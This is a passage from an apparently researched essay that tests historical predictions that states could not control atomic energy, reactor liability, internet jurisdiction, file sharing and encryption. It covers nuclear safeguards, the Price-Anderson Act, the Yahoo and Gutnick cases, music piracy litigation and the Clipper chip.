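Baruch's changes made the offer less attractive, and his quarrel over the veto was probably pointless. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, observed that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote. But the original plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows from cables in Stalin's files that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, when the Soviet position was drawing criticism. It also quotes Gromyko as saying, forty years later, that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not either.

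Zaidi and Dafoe find reluctance in Washington as well, where many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years. They also describe an obstacle that better diplomacy could not have removed. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets, and Stalin would have seen that as a threat to his country's survival. The plan was meant to remedy distrust between states, but it needed those states to trust each other first. Some of the work reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) proposes copying the plan for AI, which would face the same difficulty.

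### What did inspection achieve?

National governments kept control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In 1957 governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which relies on inspection, the method that the consultants had rejected as insufficient on its own. The agency owns no uranium mines or enrichment plants. Under its system of *safeguards*, countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors use measurements, seals and cameras to check that none has gone missing.

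The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made these checks mandatory for nearly every country. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five members that had tested a weapon before 1967 promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

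In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted" by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Medford Mail Tribune, 1963). *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Kennedy had said this would happen "unless we are successful", so the low number does not prove him wrong, but it does show that separate states could restrain the spread of nuclear weapons far better than he feared. They did much less to restrain the arsenals of countries that already had nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed countries held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

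Safeguards also missed several secret programmes:

- **Iraq.** Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly checked the declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraq worked on enrichment elsewhere on the same site.
- **Iran.** An exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002.
- **Libya.** In 2003 the government gave up a weapons programme that inspectors had not found.
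- **Syria.** In 2007 Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been an undeclared reactor.

The consultants had feared that inspectors would miss a new kind of factory, but Iraq surprised inspectors with an old enrichment method, which used magnets and which the Americans had abandoned after using it for the first bomb. Inspectors were caught out partly because they had concentrated on material that countries declared, under a rule that governments could change. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement giving its inspectors more information and wider access, though countries may decline to sign it.

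Iran is better evidence for the consultants' argument. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid enrichment for peaceful purposes, so governments have argued for more than twenty years about what Iran's plants are for. The 1946 plan would have made any national enrichment plant illegal, whatever its purpose.

North Korea's case instead supports Baruch's worry about enforcement. In 1992 inspectors found that the country's plutonium did not match its declaration, but other countries could not agree on a way to stop it, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

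### Was it luck and deterrence?

Sceptics reply that institutions deserve little credit for any of this. They argue that nuclear-armed countries have avoided atomic war through fear of retaliation and sometimes luck. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported American missiles in flight, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed that it was a false alarm. Deterrence may also explain much of why nuclear weapons spread slowly, since West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection instead of building their own.

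This is a strong argument about war. Inspectors have no power over the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear states, so safeguards cannot be the main reason those states have not fought each other. The argument is weaker on the spread of weapons. Sweden, which belonged to no alliance, gave up its weapons programme in the 1960s. Argentina and Brazil had no nuclear protector against each other, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants. Treaties did not make these countries want to stop, but inspection let each country check that its neighbour had stopped too. Protection by allies can also weaken, and DW reports that more governments are again turning to nuclear weapons for their defence.

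The claim that separate states under inspection could not control atomic energy therefore **held in part**. Inspectors missed some determined cheats, and nothing stopped the arms race the consultants wanted to prevent. But most countries that could have built a bomb did not, under an arrangement the consultants expected to collapse from rivalry. They were too confident in saying that it offered "no prospect of security", although eighty years without atomic war is too short a record to prove them wrong about the danger.

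### Could private insurance carry a reactor accident?

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors. Under ordinary liability law, a company that caused an accident would owe compensation for all the harm, until it ran out of money. Insurers had no history of accidents to base prices on, and even by pooling their resources they could offer only $60 million of cover. A 1957 study for the government estimated that the worst accident it considered would cause $7 billion in property damage. Manufacturers and power companies told Congress they would not go ahead without protection.

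The House passed the Price-Anderson Act in July 1957 and the Senate in August, with little controversy according to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*, and it became law on 2 September. The operator of a large reactor had to buy the $60 million of insurance, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The combined $560 million, 8% of the damage in the worst case, was also the most that victims could recover in total, including from the companies that supplied the parts.

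People living near two planned power stations in the Carolinas challenged the limit, and a federal trial judge struck it down in 1977. In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed his decision. It reasoned that Congress could sensibly limit liability to encourage private nuclear power, and that victims received a fair substitute for their ordinary rights. They had an assured fund, which might pay them more than a lawsuit against a bankrupt power company. They would not have to prove negligence after a serious accident, and Congress had promised to consider further help if the money ran out.

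To bring the case, the residents had to show that the Act was harming them. They argued, as the industry had, that nobody would build the stations without it, and the courts accepted that this was likely. The Supreme Court ruled that the limit was constitutional without having to decide whether a smaller subsidy or a higher limit would have worked.

By then Congress had begun to shift the cost to the industry. Since 1975 the owners of large reactors have had to promise to share the cost of an accident at any one of them beyond what private insurance covers. This pool grew with each new reactor and replaced the government's promise for large reactors when the eightieth was licensed in November 1982 (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021, *The Price-Anderson Act*). The Congressional Research Service (2025) lists the current amounts for each site and reactor, and the NRC's *Backgrounder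 on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total at more than $16 billion.

| Cover for one accident at a large reactor | 1957 | End of 1982 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million | $160 million | $500 million |
| Promised by each reactor's owner | Nothing | $5 million | About $158 million |
| Promised by the government | $500 million | Nothing | Nothing |

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, less than half of the private insurance then in force. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan caused more than $200 billion of damage, over twelve times the present American fund.

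Critics call the limit a subsidy because the industry does not pay for insurance against the largest accidents. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, replies that the Act has benefited the public "at minimal cost to the taxpayer", and Arceneaux and colleagues call the cost negligible. Both are referring to what the government has spent, but a guarantee is worth money even if nobody uses it.

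The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of a major accident, which nobody knows well. Suppose an accident on the scale of Fukushima would leave $184 billion uncovered. If the chance of such an accident in the United States is one in a thousand each year, the missing insurance is worth $184 million a year, or about $2 million for each of some 94 reactors. If the chance is one in ten thousand, it is worth a tenth of that. Some of the benefit would exist without the Act, since any company can escape its largest debts by going bankrupt. The critics are right that there is a subsidy, but the accident record cannot show whether it is large.

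The industry's claim also **held in part**. Private insurance could cover an accident like Three Mile Island, but it could not, and still cannot, cover the worst case. No one has tested whether companies would have built reactors under ordinary liability, because Congress passed the Act before the first large American nuclear power station opened. But Congress, itself an existing institution, found a way to compensate victims of moderate accidents and later made the industry pay for it.

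### Why did Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission?

While the United Nations debated international ownership of atomic energy, Congress established national ownership. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that owned the country's nuclear materials and plants and made its bombs. When Congress let private companies into the industry in 1954, it told the same commission both to promote nuclear power and to regulate its safety.

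The 1946 consultants had wanted their Authority to combine development with control, because people who built reactors would know what to look for in other people's reactors. The American commission had that expertise, but because it also promoted the industry, it had a reason to overlook problems that might cause delays. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's licensing procedures violated a general environmental statute by not taking proper account of environmental harm. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as its safety rules assumed.

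By 1974 critics of nuclear power wanted an independent regulator, and supporters hoped one would restore public confidence and speed up licensing. The oil crisis had also persuaded the government that it needed an agency to develop all forms of energy. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission that year. It made a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for safety and moved research, promotion and weapons production to a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

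## Could national law reach the internet?

In 1996 several American writers argued that a government trying to control the internet would have nothing comparable to the physical evidence of a secret bomb programme. Weapons inspectors can look for uranium and the large plants that enrich it. On the internet, the writers said, information crossed borders instantly, people often had no idea which country they were dealing with, and a state's police could not follow an offender abroad.

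The best-known version came from John Perry Barlow, a songwriter for the Grateful Dead and a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. On 8 February 1996 President Clinton signed a telecommunications act that made it a crime to post indecent material online where children could see it. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told governments that they had no moral right to rule there and no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". He wrote that legal ideas such as property and identity were about matter, which cyberspace did not contain, and that its inhabitants had no bodies there, so nobody could coerce them. He named seven countries, including China, France and the United States, that were putting up "guard posts" at its frontiers, and predicted that these would work only briefly.

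Barlow accepted that governments would still rule people's bodies. This concession weakened his argument considerably, because police can arrest the person who posts something, wherever the post has spread.

### Power, effects, legitimacy and notice

Johnson and Post, two lawyers with ties to Barlow's group, made a more careful case the same year in *Law and Borders*. They gave four reasons why law usually follows territorial borders and argued that the internet undermined all of them.

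| | Why borders suit law offline | What the internet changed, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A state can use force on people and things in its territory | Officials cannot check the volume of messages crossing the border |
| Effects | A sign over Jones' Restaurant in Rio affects nobody in Oslo | A web page has the same effect wherever people can open it |
| Legitimacy | People who live under a law have a say in making it | The people a rule affects may live anywhere |
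| Notice | Travellers know when they enter another country | Users cannot tell when they cross a border |

Johnson and Post proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place whose users and operators would make its law, much as medieval merchants developed their own rules for long-distance trade. Operators could enforce the rules by expelling offenders. They thought this suited activities that barely touched a state's vital interests, which they defined broadly. They wrote that Minnesota had no special right to ban a fraudulent investment scheme on a web page in the Cayman Islands, even if Minnesotans were visiting it.

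Their article contains several predictions that later events can test:

- Governments would fail to control information at their borders, at least if they wanted to take part in world trade.
- Filters would probably fail too, because a determined user could make his connection appear to come from somewhere else.
- Banking and securities regulators would probably "lose their battle to impose local regulations" on a global market.
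- If a state could regulate any site its residents could open, every site would have to obey every country's law at once.
- Local licensing of doctors, lawyers and teachers would not survive once their work moved online.
- The internet would develop effective legal institutions of its own, for example to govern domain names, the addresses people type to reach a site.

### The bookseller in Seattle

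Goldsmith (1998), in *Against Cyberanarchy*, replied with the example of an invented company, Digitalbook.com of Seattle, which sells *Lady Chatterley's Lover* as a download. Two customers buy it from e-mail addresses that do not reveal where they live. In the example, one is in Singapore, where the novel counts as criminal pornography, and the other is in London, where somebody else owns the copyright and the shop's terms of sale violate consumer law. The sceptics feared that national law would reach too far, arguing that the shop cannot know which laws apply and might withdraw the book everywhere to be safe. They also doubted that national law would be effective, arguing that the shop could ignore both countries because neither can stop the file at the border.

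Goldsmith, a law professor, thought the sceptics exaggerated how new the problem was. People in different countries had long harmed each other by post and telephone. When London reinsurers refused to sell certain cover to American insurers, they broke no English law, but the US Supreme Court applied American competition law because the refusal affected Americans. Several countries often had a claim to regulate the same transaction. He argued that the sceptics were comparing the internet with a tidier system, in which only one country's law governed each transaction, and that courts had abandoned that system decades earlier.

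He also distinguished default rules from mandatory ones. A default rule applies unless the parties agree otherwise, so a shop can avoid many conflicts by naming a governing law in its terms of sale, as Dell did with Texas law. A mandatory rule, such as a criminal statute, applies whatever the parties want, often because it protects somebody else. Online communities could reasonably write their own default rules, but the members of a chat room cannot consent on behalf of a person they defame or an author whose book they copy.

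Most of the article is about enforcement. Singapore can punish the bookseller only if the bookseller has staff or assets there, if a foreign court will enforce a Singaporean judgment, or if the United States will extradite somebody. Extradition normally requires that the act be a crime in both countries. A small shop in Seattle therefore has little to fear from most of the world's laws. Singapore can instead act on people and equipment at home. It can fine the buyer, make internet providers screen what they carry, or regulate the banks that handle the payment. Some people will still get the book, but Goldsmith argued that a rule can work without being perfect, as long as it makes what it bans hard or expensive enough to get.

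This is a good answer to the claim that regulation was impossible. He meant only to answer that claim and took no position on whether any particular rule was wise. In 1998, however, much of his argument rested on a forecast that tools for identifying users and filtering information would become cheaper and more accurate.

### Does scale make a difference?

Goldsmith called online dealings "functionally identical" to dealings by mail, telephone or smoke signal. Post (2002), in *Against “Against Cyberanarchy”*, replied that one online sale might be no harder for the law to handle than one sale by mail, but that a vast number of them could be a different kind of problem. He compared this to the difference between a clump of dirt rolling downhill and an avalanche.

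He asked readers to imagine a map with a light at the location of every event that affected Singapore. In 1450 nearly all the lights would have been in or around Singapore. In 1950 more of them would have been far away, but one could still have made out the country's borders. On a map of online events in 2002, the lights would have been scattered almost at random. He argued that rules about cross-border effects had worked tolerably because such effects were rare. Now that nearly every case would involve them, people would constantly be subject to laws they had never consented to.

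Post's best example was a real case in which a critic of the Church of Scientology posted its founder's writings to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, in 1995. The critic used an internet provider called Netcom, whose computers copied the texts automatically. Under copyright law it did not matter whether the company knew. But thousands of other computers had made the same copies, and the judge, Ronald Whyte, thought it made no sense to hold all their owners liable. He ruled that Netcom had not directly infringed the copyright. Post concluded that Whyte had departed from settled law because it did not work at the internet's scale.

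The case supports Post's view that old rules can break down as transactions multiply, but not the wider claim that existing institutions cannot govern the internet, because an ordinary federal judge fixed the rule. The map is less convincing because it shows every effect as equally bright. Courts usually ask whether an effect is substantial, and a slur on a Melbourne businessman matters much more in Melbourne than in Belize.

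### Could a website tell where its users were?

French law forbids the display of Nazi objects for sale. In 2000, visitors to Yahoo's American auction site could find well over a thousand of them, and two French anti-racist and Jewish groups sued in Paris. In May the judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, ordered Yahoo to make the auctions inaccessible from France. Yahoo said this was technically impossible, so he appointed three experts.

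Every device on the internet uses a numerical address, and internet providers hold these addresses in blocks. A website can often trace a visitor's address to a provider and infer the country, a method now called *geolocation*. The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) reproduces the experts' estimate of how many users could be identified as French this way. A French trade association reported that about 80% of the addresses its members assigned were identifiably French, and those members served 87% of home users, so about 70% of home users had identifiably French addresses. The main exceptions were customers of international providers such as AOL, who appeared to be in Virginia.

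Two of the experts thought Yahoo could reach nearly 90% by asking the remaining visitors to declare their nationality. The third, Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, objected that people could lie and that many would resent the question. The judge rejected Yahoo's claim that compliance was impossible, because the company already showed French advertisements to visitors from France and could check where a buyer wanted an item delivered. He gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about €15,000) a day.

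In early 2001 Yahoo banned Nazi items from its auctions for everyone, though it denied that the French order was the reason. It also asked an American court to declare the order unenforceable. It won at first, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw the case out in *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme* (2006), with the judges disagreeing about whether the dispute was ready to decide. RCFP's *Court throws out Yahoo case over French Web restrictions* (2006) describes them as sidestepping the free speech question. According to EDRi, a European digital-rights group, the majority thought it "extremely unlikely" that France could ever collect a penalty from Yahoo's American operations.

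The case is weaker proof of French power than people sometimes suggest, since Yahoo never paid and said it had acted voluntarily. It is much better evidence against Johnson and Post's argument about notice, which assumed that a site could not know where its visitors were. Four years later, Yahoo could locate most of the French ones. The experts warned that their figure might fall as more users hid their location, but geolocation became routine, and video services now use it to show different films in different countries.

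### Must every site obey every law?

Joseph Gutnick, a businessman in the Australian state of Victoria, sued the American publisher Dow Jones over an October 2000 article in the online edition of *Barron's* magazine. Dow Jones argued that New Jersey's law should apply because it had published the article there, where it kept its servers. Otherwise, it said, a publisher would have to consider the law of every country. PBS (2002) reported that, according to the company, *Barron's* had only 14 subscribers in Australia, five of them in Victoria.

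In *Dow Jones & Company Inc v Gutnick* (2002), the High Court of Australia rejected the argument that an online article is published where the publisher's servers are. Defamation law protects reputation, and an article harms a reputation only when somebody reads and understands it. Gutnick's complaint concerned his reputation in Victoria, so the harm had occurred there. The judges also doubted that a rule based on server location would be as certain as it seemed, because a publisher might put its servers wherever costs were low or keep copies in two countries. Dow Jones settled the case in 2004 and paid Gutnick damages and costs.

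Johnson and Post correctly predicted that courts would claim power over foreign websites, but they overestimated how much this would burden most sites. A publisher usually knows whom it is writing about and where that person lives, so it can guess which country's libel law matters. If it has no assets in that country, it can often ignore a judgment there. Since 2010, an American statute has barred American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of American protections for speech. The prediction that every site would have to obey every country's laws proved partly true, mainly for large companies with offices and customers in many countries.

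### Bets, banks and doctors

Online gambling became a test of Goldsmith's argument about intermediaries. He noted that Americans had long been able to bet by telephone with foreign bookmakers, but too few did so for governments to do much about it. The internet made the problem larger, which gave governments more reason to act.

Many betting sites operated legally from places such as Antigua and Gibraltar. In 2006 Congress made it a crime for gambling businesses to accept payments for unlawful online bets, and told regulators to make banks and card networks block such payments. PartyGaming, then the largest online poker company, promptly stopped taking bets from Americans. Some rivals stayed and disguised their payments. In 2011 federal prosecutors charged the founders of three of them with bank fraud and money laundering and seized their domain names. PokerStars, the biggest, left the American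 market and later agreed to pay $731 million to settle the government's claims.

Control through an intermediary works when users need a firm that is within the state's reach. The state requires that firm to refuse forbidden transactions, and the offender abroad loses most of his customers without appearing in court. It works best when there are few such firms, users cannot easily replace them, and the firms can recognise what they must block. Banks meet these conditions fairly well, although the poker companies fooled some of them for years, and offshore sites still take American bets.

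Johnson and Post criticised New Jersey's securities regulator, among others, for claiming power over any web page that state residents could open. New Jersey has licensed online casinos since 2013 and requires them to confirm that each player is physically in the state.

The prediction about banking and securities regulators proved wrong, at least for conventional finance. In 1998 the US Securities and Exchange Commission said foreign websites could advertise shares without registering in America if they took reasonable steps not to sell to Americans. National tax authorities extended their reach. Under a 2010 American law, foreign banks face a 30% tax on certain payments from the United States unless they report their American customers, and banks around the world now do so.

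Local licensing of professions also survived. An American doctor who treats patients by video generally still needs permission to practise in the state where the patient is. Many states now license doctors from other states faster, but they have not transferred licensing to an internet institution.

### Could a country filter the network?

Johnson and Post had written that electrons could cross any border undetected. Tim Wu, then a law student, answered them a year before Goldsmith did. Wu (1997), in *Cyberspace Sovereignty?*, pointed out that information travels in packets, which must pass through physical equipment inside a country to reach anyone there. A state can route all foreign traffic through a few gateways and program them to reject packets to or from certain addresses. China was already building such a system. Users could evade it by telephoning a foreign provider or encrypting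 their messages, but Wu thought few would have the money or skill.

China then had roughly 100,000 internet subscribers, so it was unclear whether the method would work for a large population. China now has more than a billion users. The government blocks Google, Facebook and many foreign news sites, and it makes Chinese platforms delete forbidden posts and check who their users are. China became the world's largest exporter of goods while maintaining such controls, contrary to the view that a trading nation could not control its digital borders.

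An experiment by the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang, published in 2019, helps to explain why imperfect filters work. They gave university students in Beijing free software that bypassed the blocks. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites unless the researchers encouraged them to. Those who were encouraged kept reading after the encouragement ended, and their political views changed. The filter had kept them from learning what the blocked sites offered, even though any of them could have got round it.

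Barlow's prediction about guard posts therefore failed. Johnson and Post were right that determined users would get through filters, but they wrongly inferred that filters would not work on everyone else.

In *Who Controls the Internet?*, Goldsmith and Wu later argued that national borders online were real and often desirable. Weitzner reviewed the book in *Law and Order in Cyberspace* and accepted that national law had reached the internet, but he objected that Goldsmith and Wu put state sovereignty above other values. He argued that when China censors political speech, respect for national law should not require other countries to give up human rights standards.

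### Age checks and European platform law

Democracies have imposed online controls more slowly, partly because their own laws restrain them. In 1997 the US Supreme Court ruled that the ban on indecent material that had provoked Barlow was unconstitutional. It found that the ban suppressed too much lawful speech among adults, and that most sites had no affordable way to check a visitor's age. The ruling gave Barlow much of what he wanted, although he had told existing institutions such as the court to stay away.

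In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the US Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority considered the burden on adults acceptable and noted how much the internet and methods of checking age had changed. Pornhub, one of the largest pornography sites, had already blocked visitors from Texas rather than check their ages, so a state law had changed what a company based in Canada showed to people in that state.

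Britain began enforcing similar checks in July 2025 under its Online Safety Act. Use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, more than doubled within weeks and then partly fell back. Pornhub's owner said in October that its British traffic was down by 77%. That figure overstates the effect on viewing, because some of the missing visitors were using VPNs and others had probably moved to sites that ignored the law. The regulator, Ofcom, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering its requests for information. 4chan refused to pay and sued Ofcom in an American court. 4chan had no British office or assets for Ofcom to act against, which is the limit on enforcement that Goldsmith had described.

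The United States had largely chosen not to regulate platforms. It gave them statutory immunity for what their users post and adopted a hands-off policy on electronic commerce in 1997. The European Union's Digital Services Act, by contrast, allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. In 2024 TikTok withdrew a scheme that paid European users to watch videos, after the European Commission opened an investigation into whether it was addictive. In December 2025, after a two-year investigation, the Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, charging Elon Musk's platform X €120 million for misleading verification badges, poor records of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. The process was slow, but the Act reached companies on another continent because they wanted European customers.

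### What did the sceptics get right?

The forecast that the internet would build its own institutions **held in part** for domain names. Since 1999, private panels have settled disputes between trademark owners and people who register those trademarks as domain names. The panels follow rules adopted by ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, and can transfer a name regardless of where its holder lives. This arrangement is close to what Johnson and Post proposed. But the American government helped set up ICANN and supervised it until 2016, and a losing party can still go to a national court.

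They were also right to worry about criminals abroad. A fraudster or extortionist does not need a lawful bank or a local office, and he can live in a country that will not extradite him. In 2024 the American, British and Australian governments named a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as the leader of LockBit, a group that locked victims' computers and demanded ransom. Police had seized many of the group's servers, but Russia does not extradite its citizens, and the United States offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest. Americans reported losses of $16.6 billion from internet crime that year. States have treaties for sharing evidence, so governments that decline to cooperate are a bigger obstacle than the network itself. The result for victims is much the same, and the claim that separate states cannot cope **held in part** for serious cybercrime.

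One country's rules can also affect people elsewhere. In December 1995 Bavarian officials threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an American online service, over discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe could not block the groups in Germany alone, so it blocked them for its customers worldwide. Better geolocation has since made it easier to limit a block to one country. In 2019 the European Union's highest court held that EU law did not require Google to remove links worldwide when a European invoked the "right to be forgotten", and that removing them from the European versions of its search engine was normally enough.

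Goldsmith replied to complaints about CompuServe that leaving Germany powerless would also have caused harm, because Germans would have had to accept whatever foreigners sent them. He was right that no rule could avoid harming anyone. But CompuServe's customers in other countries had no vote in Germany, and a company may still choose one worldwide policy because it is cheaper than writing one for each country.

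## Could the law stop file sharing and encryption?

CompuServe could obey the Bavarian officials because it ran the computers that carried the banned discussion groups. People can copy a song or encrypt a message with software on their own machines, without any company's agreement. National law was therefore more likely to fail here than anywhere else online. It did fail in part, but much less than the people who predicted its failure expected.

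### Barlow on copyright

In 1994, two years before he declared cyberspace independent, Barlow argued in the *Wired* essay *The Economy of Ideas* that copyright could not survive digital copying. Copyright had worked, he wrote, because an author's words had to become a physical object before they could reach a market. Books were hard to make, and counterfeits were easy to spot. He compared the object to a bottle and its contents to wine. The law had protected only the bottle, and on a network the wine no longer needed one. A digital copy cost nothing, crossed borders unseen and left the owner with the original.

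He concluded that intellectual property law "cannot be patched, retrofitted, or expanded" to cover digital works, and he expected it to be a "smoking heap" within a decade. He thought people had already stopped obeying it. When he asked audiences who had no unauthorised software on their computers, no more than a tenth ever raised their hands. He called the effort to extend the law as hopeless as revising land law to cover broadcasting frequencies, but Judge Wilson had done something close to that in Chicago in 1926.

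Barlow expected creators to get paid. The Grateful Dead let fans tape their concerts and had become the biggest concert draw in America. People also tended to buy the software they relied on, because they wanted support and the latest version. He predicted that sellers would make their money from performance, service and a continuing relationship with customers.

Litman accepts much of the diagnosis in *Imaginary Bottles* (2019), noting that for more than 200 years American copyright law had worked mainly by regulating the making and distribution of physical objects. But the predicted collapse did not happen.

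### Which networks could courts close?

In their 2002 paper *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers explained why courts could shut down some copying networks and not others. They used "darknet" for all the ways people share copied material, from borrowed floppy disks to file-sharing programs. They assumed that some users would always obtain a popular work in a form they could copy, that people would copy what interested them, and that fast connections would link users.

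On these assumptions, a single failure defeats a digital lock, because one person who opens it can supply everybody else. Congress had banned the tools for breaking such locks in 1998. Friedman compared these tools to wire clippers for a virtual barbed-wire fence. Code for unlocking DVDs spread around the world anyway, and some people printed it on T-shirts.

A darknet also needs a way for users to find files, and lawsuits had mostly targeted this. Napster, which started in 1999, left the songs on its users' computers but kept a central index of who had what. Record companies sued, and in February 2001 a federal appeals court held that Napster was probably liable because it knew that particular files infringed copyright and could remove them from the index. As Napster removed these listings, the service became less useful and its users left. It shut down in July.

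Grokster's software worked without a central index like Napster's. Two lower courts ruled for the company, relying on a 1984 decision that protected makers of video recorders because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In June 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. It held that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for the infringement that follows. Grokster had tried to attract former Napster users, and its advertising revenue rose as people copied more. The company closed that November.

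| System | What somebody ran centrally | What the law did |
|---|---|---|
| Early music sites | The files and the search | Lawyers' letters and lawsuits closed most of them |
| Napster | The index | A court order led it to close in 2001 |
| Grokster | A company that promoted the software | It closed in 2005 after losing in the Supreme Court |
| Gnutella and BitTorrent | Nothing essential | Courts closed some companies and sites that used them, but the networks survived |

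Gnutella and BitTorrent are published sets of instructions that any programmer can follow. Courts could still punish a company that built a business on them, as one did with LimeWire in 2010, but other programs continued to use the same network after LimeWire disappeared.

### Suing the listeners

Gnutella had no operator, but Biddle and colleagues pointed out that its users were not anonymous. Any user, including a lawyer, could see the address of a computer offering a song. Most people downloaded without sharing anything, so a small number of computers supplied most of the files. Suing the owners of those computers could therefore do disproportionate damage to the network.

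The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade body, sued 261 people for file sharing in September 2003 and had sued or threatened to sue more than 30,000 by the time it stopped in 2008. Most paid a few thousand dollars to settle. Jammie Thomas-Rasset of Minnesota went through three trials and ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs.

The suits frightened people for a while. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% at the end of the year, though some may have just stopped admitting it. A 2009 Swedish law that made file sharers easier to identify had a similar effect. The economists Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang estimated that it cut internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% in its first six months. The effect then almost disappeared, probably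 because few prosecutions followed.

The threat wore off because any one file sharer was unlikely to face legal action. If 20 million Americans were sharing files, and the campaign targeted 30,000 of them over five years, each person had about a one in 3,300 chance of hearing from a lawyer in any year. The record companies could have sued more people, but for each case they had to trace an address, get a court to order the internet provider to name its customer, and pay lawyers, while anyone could start sharing with a free program.

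### What brought the money back?

American retail revenue from recorded music peaked at $14.6 billion in 1999 and had fallen below $7 billion by 2014. Economists disagree about how much file sharing contributed to the decline. Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf compared downloads with album sales in 2002 and found almost no effect. Stan Liebowitz disputed their methods and attributed the whole decline to piracy. Most later studies have found real harm, but buyers had also become able to buy one song instead of an album.

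The recovery began after the RIAA had given up suing individuals. Fortune (2017) reported that revenue rose 11.4% in 2016, to $7.7 billion, and that streaming brought in more than half of it for the first time. By 2025 Americans had 106.5 million paid streaming accounts, according to the RIAA's *Year-End Revenue Report* (2026). The report's total of $11.5 billion for that year can't be compared with the 1999 peak, because the RIAA now counts what record companies receive instead of what customers pay (Music Business Worldwide). Customers paid $17.7 billion in 2024, which was well above the 1999 peak but more than a third below it after adjusting for inflation. Worldwide revenue has grown for eleven years in a row, according to industry figures cited in That Eric Alper's *Global Recorded Music Revenues Top $30 Billion For the First Time*.

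Low prices and convenience accounted for most of the decline in music piracy. For about $10 a month, a subscriber could immediately play nearly any song without risking mislabelled files or viruses. Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel found that Spotify drew people away from piracy, but also from paid downloads. The Microsoft engineers had advised sellers to compete with the darknet on price and ease of use because stronger copy protection would only annoy paying customers.

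Courts still played a part in the recovery. Spotify has an office, a bank account and investors, so a judge could shut it down just as Napster was shut down. It therefore needs licences, and it pays rights holders about two thirds of its revenue. If copyright had become unenforceable, a streaming company could have charged the same $10 and kept all of it. Friedman was right in 2001 when he wrote that copyright could no longer stop individuals from copying programs at home but could still stop large-scale commercial piracy.

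Barlow was wrong that copyright law would collapse. Record companies won nearly every important case between 2001 and 2010. But anyone who wanted a free copy could still get one, so the narrower claim that courts could not stop ordinary people from copying was correct.

### Why is a published cipher hard to control?

A cipher scrambles a message using a long secret number called a key. A good design stays secure even if everybody knows how it works, so cryptographers publish their designs and invite others to attack them. Each extra bit (binary digit) in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. The American government's standard used 56-bit keys, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours. At the same speed, a comparable search for a 128-bit key would take about 30 billion billion years.

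A government that wants to read encrypted messages has to keep the cipher out of people's hands or arrange to get the keys. A working encryption program may be only a few pages long. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free one called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Customs officials investigated him for three years and brought no charges. In 1995 MIT Press printed the code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books.

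Eric Hughes, one of the activists who called themselves cypherpunks, wrote in their 1993 manifesto that nobody could destroy software or shut down a widely dispersed system.

### From the Clipper chip to the end of export controls

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed Clipper, an encryption chip for telephones that would let police decrypt calls. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had designed it. Two government offices would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with a warrant could obtain both halves. Each call also carried a data field that identified the chip. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the system by sending a fake field. The chip used a 16-bit check to confirm that the field was genuine, which allowed only 65,536 possibilities, so a computer could find a passing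 fake in under an hour.

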